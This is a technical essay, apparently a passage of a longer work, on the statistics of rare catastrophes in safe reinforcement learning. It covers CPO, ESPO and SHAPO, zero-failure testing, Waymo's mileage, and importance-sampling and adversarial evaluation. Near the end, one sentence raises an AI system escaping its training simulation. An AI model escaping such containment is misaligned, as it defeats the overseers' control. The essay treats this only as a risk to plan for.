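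Collecting batches of 100,000 episodes may be feasible in a simulator. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid went through about 275,000 episodes in 8 hours on 32 processors. At that pace, each batch would take about three hours, and 500 updates would take two months. Each batch would give CPO a rough estimate of the risk, with a relative error of 32%. But the direction of each correction would still depend on about ten failed episodes, which isn't much for a network with thousands of parameters.

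Some methods adjust the batch size during training. One is efficient safe policy optimisation (ESPO), which Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*. When the estimated cost is well above the limit, ESPO only reduces cost, and when it is well below, ESPO only raises reward. In a band around the limit, it does both. ESPO enlarges the batch if the estimated cost is inside this band and the direction that raises reward would also raise cost. Otherwise it shrinks the batch.

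Across five simulated tasks, ESPO used 22.5% to 36% fewer steps than the methods it was compared with, according to the totals in the paper's tables. (The abstract gives 25% to 29%.) In these comparisons, its batches were at most 10% larger and at most 50% smaller than the standard size. In one task, 298 of the 500 updates optimised reward alone and 3 optimised cost alone.

This saving is useful when costs are frequent. The cost limits in these tasks ranged from 0.5 to 1,400 per episode. If episodes last 1,000 steps, even a policy at the 0.5 limit incurs about ten costs in a standard batch of 20,000 steps, 2,000 times as many as in the warehouse.

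ESPO's rule is unsuitable for rare catastrophes because it collects less data when detecting them requires more. An estimate of zero normally counts as well below the limit, so ESPO would optimise only for reward and shrink the batch. If it cut the warehouse batch by 40%, to 30 episodes, the chance of a catastrophe in the batch would fall from 0.5% to 0.3%.

A designer could instead keep collecting data until the batch contains ten catastrophes. The more dangerous the policy, the smaller the batch would be. But every update would require ten catastrophes, so this method too is only suitable for simulators.

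### Remembering earlier failures

Another remedy is to store each catastrophic episode and reuse it in later updates. One difficulty is that these episodes come from older policies, and reweighting whole episodes to match the current policy is too imprecise to be useful.

The robot can instead face the old situations again under its current policy. Uesato and colleagues tested trained agents this way, rerunning the starting conditions that had led to failures in training, the most recent first. For the humanoid, this method typically took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, compared with about 110,000 for randomly chosen starts. But one of the five humanoids they tested no longer failed in any of the old situations, although it still failed in others. They note that an agent may learn to handle the particular cases it trained on without eliminating all possible failures.

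In the warehouse, if catastrophes occurred at the tolerated rate, the replay memory would hold only two or three of them after 500 ordinary updates. Replaying them could teach the robot to avoid repeating those accidents, which is worth doing, but would be little help in estimating its current accident rate. Averaging the cost over many past batches doesn't solve this either, because an average with ten expected catastrophes would have to cover 2,000 batches, and therefore 2,000 different policies.

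If the cost network learned from an earlier catastrophe that fast driving near a blind corner is dangerous, it can give b a useful direction even when the current batch is empty. But CPO keeps training the network on new batches, in which nearly every cost is zero, and this lowers its predictions of danger. If each empty batch lowers them by 5%, then 8% of the original prediction is left after 50 empty batches, and almost nothing is left after 200, which is the average wait for the next catastrophe.

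The designer can slow the forgetting by mixing stored catastrophes into the network's training data. But catastrophes would then be far more common in that data than in reality, so the network would overestimate the risk unless the designer corrected for this. Its predictions would also need to be very accurate, because an error of 0.001 in a predicted probability, negligible in most applications, is ten times the limit here. The network is therefore more trustworthy for identifying dangerous situations than for showing that the policy meets its limit.

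### Giving rare actions more weight

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) changes the policy update to get more out of the unsafe actions that a batch does contain. The change can be added to CPO, Lagrangian methods and others. The algorithm first looks for a nearby policy that performs worse according to the current batch, then updates the original policy using the gradient computed at the worse one. This is meant to make the update pessimistic about how well the current policy really performs.

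To show the effect, they analyse a policy that draws its actions from a bell curve. Let a be an action's distance from the policy's average action, in standard deviations, and A its advantage, with costs counted against it. The action's ordinary contribution to the gradient has size |A|a. With SHAPO it becomes

|A| × Δ × exp((a² − Δ²)/2)

where Δ is a − ρ for a bad action and a + ρ for a good one, and ρ sets how far away the worse policy is. With ρ = 0.1, as in their illustration, a bad action three standard deviations from the average gets about 30% more weight than usual, and a good one gets about 24% less. At one standard deviation, the difference is only 1%.

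This analysis considers each action separately, but the algorithm finds a single worse policy for the whole batch, so the weights in a real update will differ.

A rare action also need not be catastrophic. SHAPO gives more weight to harmful actions in the batch, but it can't do this when there are none. In the version for CPO, which treats reward and cost separately, the cost surrogate is zero for every nearby policy if the batch contains no costs and the cost network predicts none, so SHAPO can't find a policy with a higher predicted cost. In the Lagrangian version, the worse policy is one that earns less reward. The update would then give less weight to unusual actions that earned extra reward, such as taking a corner very fast. That might make the robot more cautious, but it would discourage harmless shortcuts as much as dangerous ones.

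Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several existing methods and tested it on four simulated tasks, with five training runs each. In two tasks, a robot had to reach goals or press buttons with a cost limit of 10, and training lasted 10 million steps. In the other two, an ant and a two-legged walker had to run without falling, and training lasted 5 million steps. SHAPO improved safety, reward or both on every task. Mani and colleagues tuned SHAPO's extra settings but left those of the original methods fixed, which may account for part of the improvement.

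It also reduced the number of high-cost episodes, which is the result closest to the warehouse problem. But failures were common in these tests. The walker's 95th-percentile episode cost stayed near 1, so the paper reports the 80th percentile instead. Since each fall counts as a violation, this suggests that the walker fell in roughly 5% of episodes or more, at least 500 times the warehouse tolerance.

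## Checking by trials that a policy is safe

A training log without catastrophes is weak evidence of safety, partly because the policy changes after every 50 episodes. To find out whether a particular policy meets its limit, the designer has to stop changing it and run it many more times.

### Testing one policy

The designer first freezes everything that affects the robot's behaviour, including whether it draws each action at random from the policy's probabilities or always takes the most likely one. Uesato and colleagues found that always taking the most likely action roughly halved the failure rate of a simulated car, so test results from one mode don't apply to the other.

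Before the trials, the designer fixes what counts as a catastrophe, the tolerated probability ε of one, and the acceptable chance α of passing a policy whose probability of catastrophe exceeds ε. The robot then runs n episodes under the conditions it will meet at work, and the policy passes only if none of them ends in catastrophe.

A policy with a catastrophe probability of exactly ε gets through n independent episodes without one with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. A more dangerous policy has a smaller chance. The test is therefore strict enough if

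(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − ε), which is very close to ln(1/α)/ε when ε is small. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the robot needs about 3/ε episodes without a catastrophe. For 99% confidence, it needs about 4.6/ε.

| Tolerated probability ε | Failure-free episodes for 95% confidence | Batches of 50 | Driving time for one robot |
|---|---|---|---|
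| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 60 | 3.5 days |
| 10⁻⁴ (warehouse) | 30,000 | 600 | 35 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 6,000 | 11 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 60,000 | 9.5 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 600,000 | 95 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 6 million | 950 years |

Testing one policy in the warehouse uses as much data as 600 updates, which is more than a whole training run of 500. Uesato and colleagues had the same problem with their humanoid, which fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall required over 300,000 random episodes, more than training had taken.

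They describe 1/ε episodes as the least that a test needs. That is a bare minimum, because a policy exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of getting through 1/ε episodes without a catastrophe. With 2/ε episodes the chance is 14%. (Their appendix puts it at more than half, which is a slip.)

### What a pass means

A confidence of 95% means that a policy over the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a policy that passes is safe, which also depends on how likely the policy was to be safe before the trials. Suppose a designer tests 100 policies, of which 90 are just over the limit and 10 are ten times safer than required. On average, about 4.5 of the unsafe policies and 7.4 of the safe ones will pass, so nearly 40% of the policies that pass are unsafe.

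The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent, but episodes from one robot driving for 35 days in one building may be far from independent. Suppose that a delivery blocks the main aisle on one day in 100, that catastrophes happen only on those days, and that 1% of episodes on those days end in catastrophe. The overall rate is then 1 in 10,000, which is the limit, but the 35 days of testing have a 70% chance of including no such day. The policy would therefore pass about 70% of the time instead of 5%. A designer can reduce this problem by spreading the episodes over many robots, sites and seasons, although that makes the test harder to organise.

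### Choosing the right formula

Anyone who looks up how many samples an average needs will probably find Hoeffding's inequality, which Uesato and colleagues also use. For a cost between 0 and 1 it gives

P(J ≥ Ĵ + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

where J is the true average and Ĵ the average in the test. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = 1.5/ε². For the warehouse that is 150 million episodes without a single catastrophe, or 5,000 times as many as the zero-failure rule requires.

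Both results are correct, but Hoeffding's inequality must also hold for costs that vary as much as a coin toss, and it does not use the low variance of the cost when catastrophes are rare.

Exact binomial limits, also known as Clopper–Pearson limits, can also be used when catastrophes have occurred in the trials. After k catastrophes in n episodes, the 95% upper limit is the per-episode probability of catastrophe at which k or fewer catastrophes would occur 5% of the time. With no catastrophes, the limit is about 3/n, which is the zero-failure rule. It is 4.74/n with one catastrophe, 6.30/n with two and 7.75/n with three.

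### When a catastrophe occurs in the test

Suppose the robot runs somebody over in one of its 30,000 test episodes. The upper limit on its catastrophe rate rises to 1.6 in 10,000, so the policy fails the test. The policy could well be safe, though, because the simple estimate of its catastrophe rate is a third of the tolerated rate.

A designer who extends the test to 47,400 episodes after one catastrophe gives a policy exactly at the limit a 7.6% chance of passing overall, instead of 5%. The extension may be tempting because one catastrophe in that many episodes gives an upper limit of 1 in 10,000, but it adds a second chance to pass that the original calculation did not include. If the designer keeps extending the test after every further catastrophe, that policy will eventually pass, given unlimited time.

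A second chance is legitimate if the designer plans for it in advance. For example, the policy could pass after 36,900 episodes without a catastrophe, or after 49,900 with one. A policy whose catastrophe rate is exactly at the limit has a 2.5% chance of passing each way, or 5% in total.

The designer will also want to find and correct the cause of the accident. This is sensible, but the corrected policy is a new policy, so its count starts again from zero. Retesting the old policy until it passes is unsound, because a policy at the limit has a better than even chance of passing at least one of 14 tests.

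### Safe policies that fail

The zero-failure test rejects most unsafe policies, but it also rejects many safe ones. A policy three times safer than required averages one catastrophe in 30,000 episodes, so it passes only 37% of the time. One that is ten times safer passes 74% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a policy has to be about 28 times safer than the limit.

A safe policy is more likely to pass if the test is longer and allows some catastrophes. In every row of the next table, a policy exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time.

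| Catastrophes allowed | Episodes | Pass rate if twice as safe as required | Three times as safe | Ten times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 37% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 53% | 92% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 46% | 74% | 99% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 77% | 97% | nearly 100% |

The last row is a reasonable choice in a simulator if the designer expects the policy to be about three times safer than the limit, but few people would agree to a test plan in a real warehouse that allows the robot to run over ten people.

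### Testing every update

CPO is supposed to keep every policy during training within the limit, so a designer who wants evidence of this has to test every policy. If each of the 500 tests had a confidence of 95% and every policy was exactly at the limit, about 25 would pass by luck. To keep the chance of even one such pass at 5%, the designer has to divide the 5% among the tests, which leaves 0.01% for each. Then

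n = ln(10,000) / 0.0001 ≈ 92,000

The 500 tests need 46 million failure-free episodes in total. That is over 1,800 times as many episodes as the training run had, and one robot would take 146 years to complete them.

If the policies have a catastrophe rate at the limit and the tests do not stop early, about 4,600 catastrophes occur during testing. Stopping each test at the first catastrophe caps the number at one per policy, or 500. The training run would cause only 2.5 at the same rate, so even with early stopping, testing every update on a real floor would hurt about 200 times as many people as training without tests.

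Even if every policy were ten times safer than required, about 60% would fail the stricter test, and testing would cause about 300 catastrophes. For a 95% chance that all 500 pass, each policy's catastrophe rate would have to be about 1 in 900 million.

### Real trials and simulated ones

Testing on a real floor is circular, because the robot must work among people for 30,000 episodes to establish whether it may work among people. I think this is defensible only when other evidence already suggests that the policy is much safer than the limit, and the trials are used to confirm that judgement. Replacing the people with dummies would remove the danger, but the test would then leave out how people behave.

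Simulation removes the danger and most of the expense. Uesato and colleagues' simulated humanoid took about 2.5 seconds of processor time per episode. At that rate, 46 million episodes would take about six weeks on 32 processors. A warehouse with people in it would be slower to simulate, but a company with a large computing cluster could still run the trials even if each one took ten times as long.

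A simulated test puts an upper limit on the catastrophe rate only in the simulator. Suppose that the simulated floor is always dry, and that skidding on wet patches causes a catastrophe in 5 of every 10,000 real episodes. The policy can pass a simulated test of any length and still have five times the tolerated rate of 1 in 10,000. More simulated episodes reduce the error due to chance, but not the error due to leaving out wet patches. Real driving can check the simulator on things that come up often, such as braking distances and how often people step into the robot's path, but it can't check the rare combinations that matter most.

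### Testing fewer policies

If all training happens in a simulator, only the deployed policy needs testing, and the number of test episodes drops from 46 million to 30,000. The designer still has to choose which policy to test. The last one may not be the safest, since the safety of Uesato and colleagues' humanoids rose and fell during training, and random trials are a slow way to find a better one. When 50 versions were compared over a total of about 500,000 random episodes, 36 never fell, and the data could not show which of those was safest.

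A designer can save ten promising policies and test them all, but each extra test increases the chance that an unsafe policy will pass. Keeping the overall confidence at 95% raises the number of test episodes required to 53,000 per policy.

Testing only every fiftieth policy during training on a real floor takes ten tests, but the 49 policies between one test and the next drive among people untested. Passing at update 50 is weak evidence that the policy at update 51 is safe, because a CPO step can more than double a risk that does not appear in the batch.

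### Stopping a test early

In a sequential test, the designer checks the results after every episode and stops as soon as they are clear enough. This saves a lot of time with bad policies. A policy that has a catastrophe in 1% of episodes will have its first after 100 episodes on average, and even one exactly at the limit will have its first after an average of 10,000.

No acceptance rule can save time on a policy with a perfect record. Suppose a rule accepts any policy that completes m episodes without a catastrophe. A policy whose chance of catastrophe per episode is exactly the limit, ε, does this with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, so the rule accepts it at least that often. For that probability to be at most 5%, m must be at least about 30,000. Better training makes perfect records more common, so the designer has to run the full number of episodes more often.

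No stopping rule can avoid this minimum if the designer tests the policy on ordinary random episodes and assumes nothing else about it. A designer who knows which episodes are more likely to contain a catastrophe can avoid the minimum by choosing those.

### Reusing old episodes

Successive policies resemble each other, so reweighting can carry one policy's test results over to the next. Let W be the largest ratio, over all possible episodes, of an episode's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. The new policy's catastrophe probability is at most W times the old policy's. If the old policy has driven 30,000 × W episodes without a catastrophe, the new one meets the limit with 95% confidence before it has driven any.

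Whether this helps depends on how many decisions the update affects. If only the decision at the blind corner changes, W is 1.14, as in the earlier example, and 34,200 old episodes are enough. If ten decisions change this much, W is 3.7 and about 111,000 are needed. If all 1,000 decisions change, W is about 10⁵⁷. An ordinary CPO update can change the policy a little almost everywhere, so old tests would rarely be much use. A designer who corrects one fault and leaves everything else alone can make much better use of them.

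The usual estimate from reweighted data is the average of the reweighted costs, but if the old episodes contain no catastrophe, that average is 0 however dangerous the new policy is.

### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh made this kind of test part of training in 2015. Their method, high-confidence policy improvement, keeps the old policy unless a new one passes a test on recorded data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes the steps:

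1. Split the recorded episodes into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a new policy on the training part.
3. Mix the new policy with the old one in steps of 10%, from entirely new to entirely old.
4. Reweight the test part to estimate the return of each mixture, and compute a lower confidence limit for it.
5. Adopt the mixture with the highest lower limit.

The split matters because a policy tends to look good on the data that shaped it. CPO's line search has no such split. Mixing the new policy with the old one keeps the weights smaller. A mixture that is 10% new slows down at the blind corner with probability 0.507, so the ratio for that decision falls from 1.14 to 1.014. But over 1,000 such decisions, the largest weight is still about a million.

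*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies a version of this rule to self-driving cars. The car adopts a candidate policy if the lower limit on the candidate's return is above the current policy's estimated return, and otherwise keeps the current one. According to the paper, performance should rise steadily as a result. One weakness is that the comparison allows no margin for error in the estimate of the current policy's return, so if that estimate is too low, the car can adopt a worse policy.

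Thomas and colleagues studied three methods for finding the lower limit. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) lists them as a concentration inequality (such as Hoeffding's), Student's t-test, and the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times. The t-test assumes the average follows a bell curve. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls an algorithm "safe" if it proposes a policy below the required performance with probability at most δ, and "semi-safe" if this guarantee depends on a false but reasonable assumption. By this definition, algorithms that use the t-test or the bootstrap are only semi-safe. The paper also notes that calling a policy "safe" describes our belief given the data, not the policy itself. The policy's true cost return can still be above its limit.

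For rare catastrophes the assumption is no longer reasonable. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses a one-sided t-test to put an upper limit on a policy's cost. The usual formula is the sample mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation divided by √n. If the data contain no catastrophe, this limit is 0 whether there are 50 episodes or two, and the CVaR formula and Cantelli's bound gave the same result. The bootstrap also gives 0, because resampling a list of zeros produces only zeros. After 50 episodes without a catastrophe, an exact binomial upper limit on the probability of one would be about 6%, so those episodes are only weak evidence that the policy is safe.

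The tests work much better on ordinary returns. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) develops a successor in which the new policy can abstain in some cases and leave those to the old policy. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method adopted, at most 5% of the time, a policy that was no real improvement, as intended. Leaving most decisions to a policy with a long record also seems a good idea for the warehouse, since it keeps W small.

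Even for ordinary returns, requiring high confidence often leaves the old policy in place for lack of data. When *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* compared its own method with the 2015 one, it ran the 2015 method's test at a confidence of 10% or none at all, which leaves little of the protection.

Comparing two policies is also harder than checking one against a fixed limit. Suppose the current warehouse policy causes catastrophes at the tolerated rate and the candidate causes them half as often. To have an 80% chance of showing at 95% confidence that the candidate is safer, the designer needs to run each policy for about 360,000 fresh episodes, which would cause roughly 50 catastrophes in total.

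### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock estimated that driverless cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability. The fleets of the time would have taken tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before their release.

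The lower end of their range comes from the zero-failure rule. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, RAND used a binomial calculation with failure-free miles and a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. Showing that a car is only somewhat safer than people takes many more miles. If its death rate is 20% below the benchmark, it takes about 5 billion miles to distinguish its roughly 43 deaths from the 54 expected at the benchmark rate.

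GlobalSpec quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Even if no one had died over that distance, it could only have shown that the cars' death rate was less than about 210 times the benchmark.

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the 275 million miles in RAND's simplest test. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, the company added 50 million miles in three months and now runs more than 4,000 cars. At that pace, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months, so RAND's time estimate is out of date, although its distance estimate still holds.

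Clubic also reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. At RAND's benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, which is too few for a meaningful comparison unless the cars had none. Waymo instead compares crashes that cause serious injury or death, which are far more frequent. The table shows its figures by area. The crash counts are calculated from its published percentages, and the upper limits are exact one-sided 95% limits based on those counts.

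| Area | Million miles | Serious crashes | Upper limit per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Overall the result is clear, since even the upper limit is about a seventh of the human rate. The perfect record in Atlanta is weaker evidence because it covers a short distance. Waymo reports a 100% reduction there, but a driver with the human crash rate would have had a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash.

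These numbers warrant some caution because Waymo produced them itself and can classify a crash as serious only once it has the police report. When it can't get the report in time, it marks the crash as unknown, and one or two missing crashes would noticeably change a total of three. On the other hand, the benchmark for serious crashes isn't corrected for those that human drivers never report, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

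An independent study supports the general picture for less serious crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin they had 4% more police-reportable crashes, though the sample was small.

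Waymo's mileage data doesn't test one fixed policy before release. The miles come from commercial service on public roads, and they presumably cover many versions, because Waymo approves its software one release at a time. If a new version had a fault that caused one extra serious crash in 10 million miles, it would have to drive about 30 million miles before there was a 95% chance of at least one such crash. Waymo decides beforehand whether a version is ready, using a safety case, which is a structured argument that combines a description of the system with the results of many kinds of test. It uses the road data only afterwards, to check that this process works.

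## Finding failures with fewer trials

Testing on 30,000 random episodes is inefficient mainly because nearly all of them are uneventful. A designer who knows which conditions are dangerous can run more of the trials under those conditions, then correct the results to account for how much less often they occur in the real warehouse.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws trials from a distribution richer in failures, then reweights the results to recover the true failure rate. Suppose again that catastrophes happen only when a delivery blocks the main aisle, this time at the start of 1% of episodes, and that 1% of those episodes end in one, which makes 1 in 10,000 overall. In a simulator, the designer can block the aisle in half of all episodes instead. Each episode's weight is the true frequency of its starting condition divided by the frequency in the test:

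blocked aisle: 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02

clear aisle: 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98

Out of 2,000 test episodes, about 1,000 start with a blocked aisle, and about 10 of those end in catastrophe. The estimate is 10 × 0.02 / 2,000 = 0.0001, which is correct. Random testing would take 100,000 episodes to produce ten catastrophes, 50 times as many. The reduction is greater when failures are more concentrated. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports the same pattern when applying importance sampling to language models that rarely get school maths problems wrong.

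The saving also depends on the designer being right about where the danger is. Suppose that half of the catastrophes happen with the aisle clear. About 95% of the time, the 1,000 clear-aisle episodes will contain none, and the estimate will be around half the true risk. In the remaining 5%, a catastrophe with a weight of 1.98 adds about 0.001 to the estimate, ten times the true risk. These errors cancel over many repetitions, so the method is unbiased, but a designer who runs the test once will probably underestimate the risk.

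### Learning from weaker agents

Usually nobody knows in advance which conditions are dangerous, so Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from an episode's starting conditions. The agent under test failed too rarely to provide enough examples. Their humanoid would have fallen only two or three times in a run as long as its whole training.

They used the training records instead, because earlier versions of the agent had failed much more often. The network also received the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so that it could separate the effect of a dangerous starting condition from the effect of a bad agent. If the earlier versions fail 100 times as often in the same situations, the records contain 100 times as many failures to learn from. The predicted probabilities may all be too high by the same factor,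 but this doesn't matter because the method only uses them to compare starting conditions.

The method was tested on two simulated tasks. In one, a car drives around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. The starting condition is the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers. In the other, a humanoid starts in a random standing pose and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres.

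To search for a failure, the algorithm draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. Drawing a new set each time gives some protection against errors in the predictor, which might otherwise make the algorithm test the same harmless track every time.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
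|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Risk estimate within a factor of three, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Risk estimate within a factor of three, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The figures for a first failure are medians over five agents. For the humanoid, the search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours. The figures for risk estimates are the numbers of episodes needed for 95% of the estimates to fall within a factor of three of the true risk.

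The predictor cuts the number of trials needed to find one failure by a factor of about 200 for driving and 3,000 for the humanoid, but it cuts the number needed to estimate the risk by a factor of only about 15 and 34. The reduction is smaller because an estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion, while a search can stop at the first failure of any kind.

For estimation, the algorithm therefore spreads its trials more widely. If p(x) is the natural frequency of a starting condition x and f(x) is its probability of failure, the estimate is most precise when x's share of the trials is proportional to

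p(x) × √f(x)

The square root comes from minimising the variance of the estimate. If q(x) is x's share of the trials, the variance depends on the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x) over all starting conditions, which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x).

Suppose that an episode in the warehouse ends in catastrophe with probability 0.01 if the aisle is blocked and one in a million if it is clear. Multiplying the square roots of these probabilities, 0.1 and 0.001, by the natural frequencies, 0.01 and 0.99, gives almost equal numbers, so the best plan is to block the aisle in half the trials. Using f instead of its square root would block the aisle in 99% of them. A catastrophe in a clear aisle would then have a weight of about 100, and the estimate would be no more precise than one from random testing.

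Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid, whose reliability had risen and fallen during training. The version they chose with it was over three times as reliable as the one they could choose by random testing with the same number of episodes.

This approach assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. Suppose that early versions of the warehouse robot run people over because they brake too late, while the final version brakes well but sometimes knocks a shelf onto someone. A predictor trained on the early versions will direct the trials to blind corners, where the final version is safe. The trials may miss the shelf accidents entirely, which would make the estimated failure rate too low.

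Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer some protection. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, and the one for the humanoid predicted a higher risk for poses unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random result if it contains several failures. The whole procedure then takes at most twice as long as random testing alone, but it doesn't find an overlooked kind of failure any sooner.

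In their experiments the predictors seem to have missed little, because the estimates agreed with the results of 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. Most designers would have no such results to compare with, since they would use a predictor to avoid running those episodes.

### Treating the environment as an adversary

The danger in an episode depends on more than its starting conditions, since a person can step in front of the robot at any point. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called Accelerated Policy Evaluation (APE), which changes the probabilities of events at every step. It treats the environment as an adversary whose policy might control another car or the errors in a motor.

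APE estimates v(s), the probability of a catastrophe from state s onwards, and uses it to make dangerous events more likely:

new probability = original probability × v(next state) / v(current state)

Suppose the current risk is 0.0001, and there is a 0.01 probability that a person steps out, which would raise the risk to 0.009. APE raises the probability of stepping out to 0.01 × 0.009 / 0.0001 = 0.9. If the person steps out, the weight is 0.01/0.9, and multiplying it by the new risk of 0.009 gives 0.0001 again. The same is true if the person stays put. With perfect values of v, every simulated episode would end in catastrophe and give exactly the right estimate. APE no longer needs the square root because it also controls the chance events after the start.

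APE is meant to estimate the values of v, so it starts with rough ones and improves them after each step, which in turn improves the adversary. Xu and colleagues prove that both converge to the right answer when there are finitely many states and actions. For larger problems they use function approximators, which the proof doesn't cover.

In a small grid world with a failure rate of about 4 in 1,000, APE settled on an estimate after about 550 episodes, while random testing took 19,300. In a harder test, a car turned left at a junction while the adversary drove an oncoming car, and the true probability of a crash was 1.7 in a million. Random testing needs about 1.8 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a crash. APE needed about 1,000 episodes for its estimate, and by the end its adversary was causing a crash in 75% of episodes.

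Xu and colleagues say that APE converged to the true value here, which seems too strong a claim. Over five runs, its estimates averaged 2.8 in a million, with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million. These results are useful for indicating the order of magnitude, but they are not enough to show that the car meets a particular limit.

A rival method in the same test used a cross-entropy search, which repeatedly shifts the sampling distribution towards the failures found so far. It produced crashes more often than APE did, yet its estimate was close to zero in every run. Xu and colleagues suspect that its adversary had concentrated on only some of the ways to crash. An estimate can therefore be wrong even when a method finds many failures and its runs agree closely.

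APE needs a simulator in which the designer can adjust the chance events and knows their true probabilities. If people step out twice as often as the designer believes, the estimate of that risk will be half what it should be. When crashes are very rare, APE also needs a starting adversary that already causes some. For the junction, Xu and colleagues began by making the other car's driving more varied than in the real task.

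### A guess with a grain of truth

In *Online Learning 2*, Ryan Carey wrote up Jessica Taylor's argument about how good a guess at the dangerous situations has to be. A learner can try out several policies in an exploration phase before choosing one to deploy. Catastrophes are acceptable during exploration because the trials are simulated or human overseers merely evaluate the choices, but the deployed policy should almost never cause one. A policy's score is its reward minus risk/τ, where τ is the risk tolerance.

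When τ = 0.0001, a catastrophe that is certain to happen lowers the score by 10,000. Carey's bound on the number of trials grows with the square of the range of possible scores, so a small τ makes the bound very large.

Taylor proposes drawing the trials from a guess about where catastrophes lie. The guess contains "a grain of truth" if, for every policy, it gives each situation a probability of at least 1/a times its share of the policy's catastrophes. If a is 20 and blocked aisles account for 60% of a policy's catastrophes, the guess must give blocked aisles a probability of at least 3%. The reweighted risk in any trial is then at most a times the policy's total risk. Very risky policies could still receive extreme scores, so the scheme caps the penalty, which doesn't change which policy is best. Together, these steps reduce the range of the scores from 10,000 to about 20 and the bound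 on the number of trials by a factor of about 250,000.

This comparison exaggerates the saving. In the comments, one reader suspected that the quadratic dependence on a was an artefact of the proof, and a reply agreed that it was "almost certainly unnecessary". To see why, suppose each situation's description fully determines whether a given policy has a catastrophe there. A policy with any catastrophes will then have one in at least 1/a of the trials drawn from the guess. By the 3/ε rule, 3a trials without a catastrophe are enough for 95% confidence, or 60 trials if a is 20. Random testing takes 30,000, so a fair estimate of the saving is a factor of about 500.

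A further reply is that the scheme does more than such a test, because it can accept a small risk for more reward instead of requiring zero risk. Either way, the number of trials now depends on how good the guess is rather than on how rare catastrophes are.

A bad guess can make the test take longer than random testing. If a policy is dangerous only when there is a wet patch by one shelf, and the guess includes that patch in one trial in a million, then a is a million. The designer can limit the delay by drawing half of the trials at random. For a policy at the tolerated rate, a is then at most 20,000, and the test takes at most twice as long as random testing. Uesato and colleagues get the same protection by running random tests in parallel.

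Carey concedes that it may be very hard to find a guess with a grain of truth for all policies and situations. The learner also has to know how often each situation occurs in deployment. If an AI system could escape from its training simulation, failures during exploration would be unacceptable.

Carey connects the idea to Paul Christiano's "Learning with catastrophes" and to red teams, which are groups that deliberately look for a system's failures. In Carey's version, the guess takes the place of the red team. A commenter preferred to call this adversarial training and to keep "red team" for people, or a trustworthy AI, acting as the adversary.

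### Putting the failures into training

Adversarial training adds the situations that caused failures to the training data. Uesato and colleagues did a simple version of this by hand, training their driving agents on tracks with sharper turns than those in the real task. This cut the failure rate by a factor of about 20. They also suggested extending their methods to constrained training but did not try it.

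For CPO, the benefit could be large. If the designer blocked the aisle in half of the training episodes, 22% of 50-episode batches would contain a catastrophe at the tolerated rate, instead of 0.5%. After reweighting, one catastrophe in a batch would give an estimated cost of 0.0004, four times the limit instead of 200 times. A batch of 2,000 episodes would measure the risk as precisely as 100,000 random ones. At the speed of the humanoid simulation, 500 updates would take about 29 hours instead of two months.

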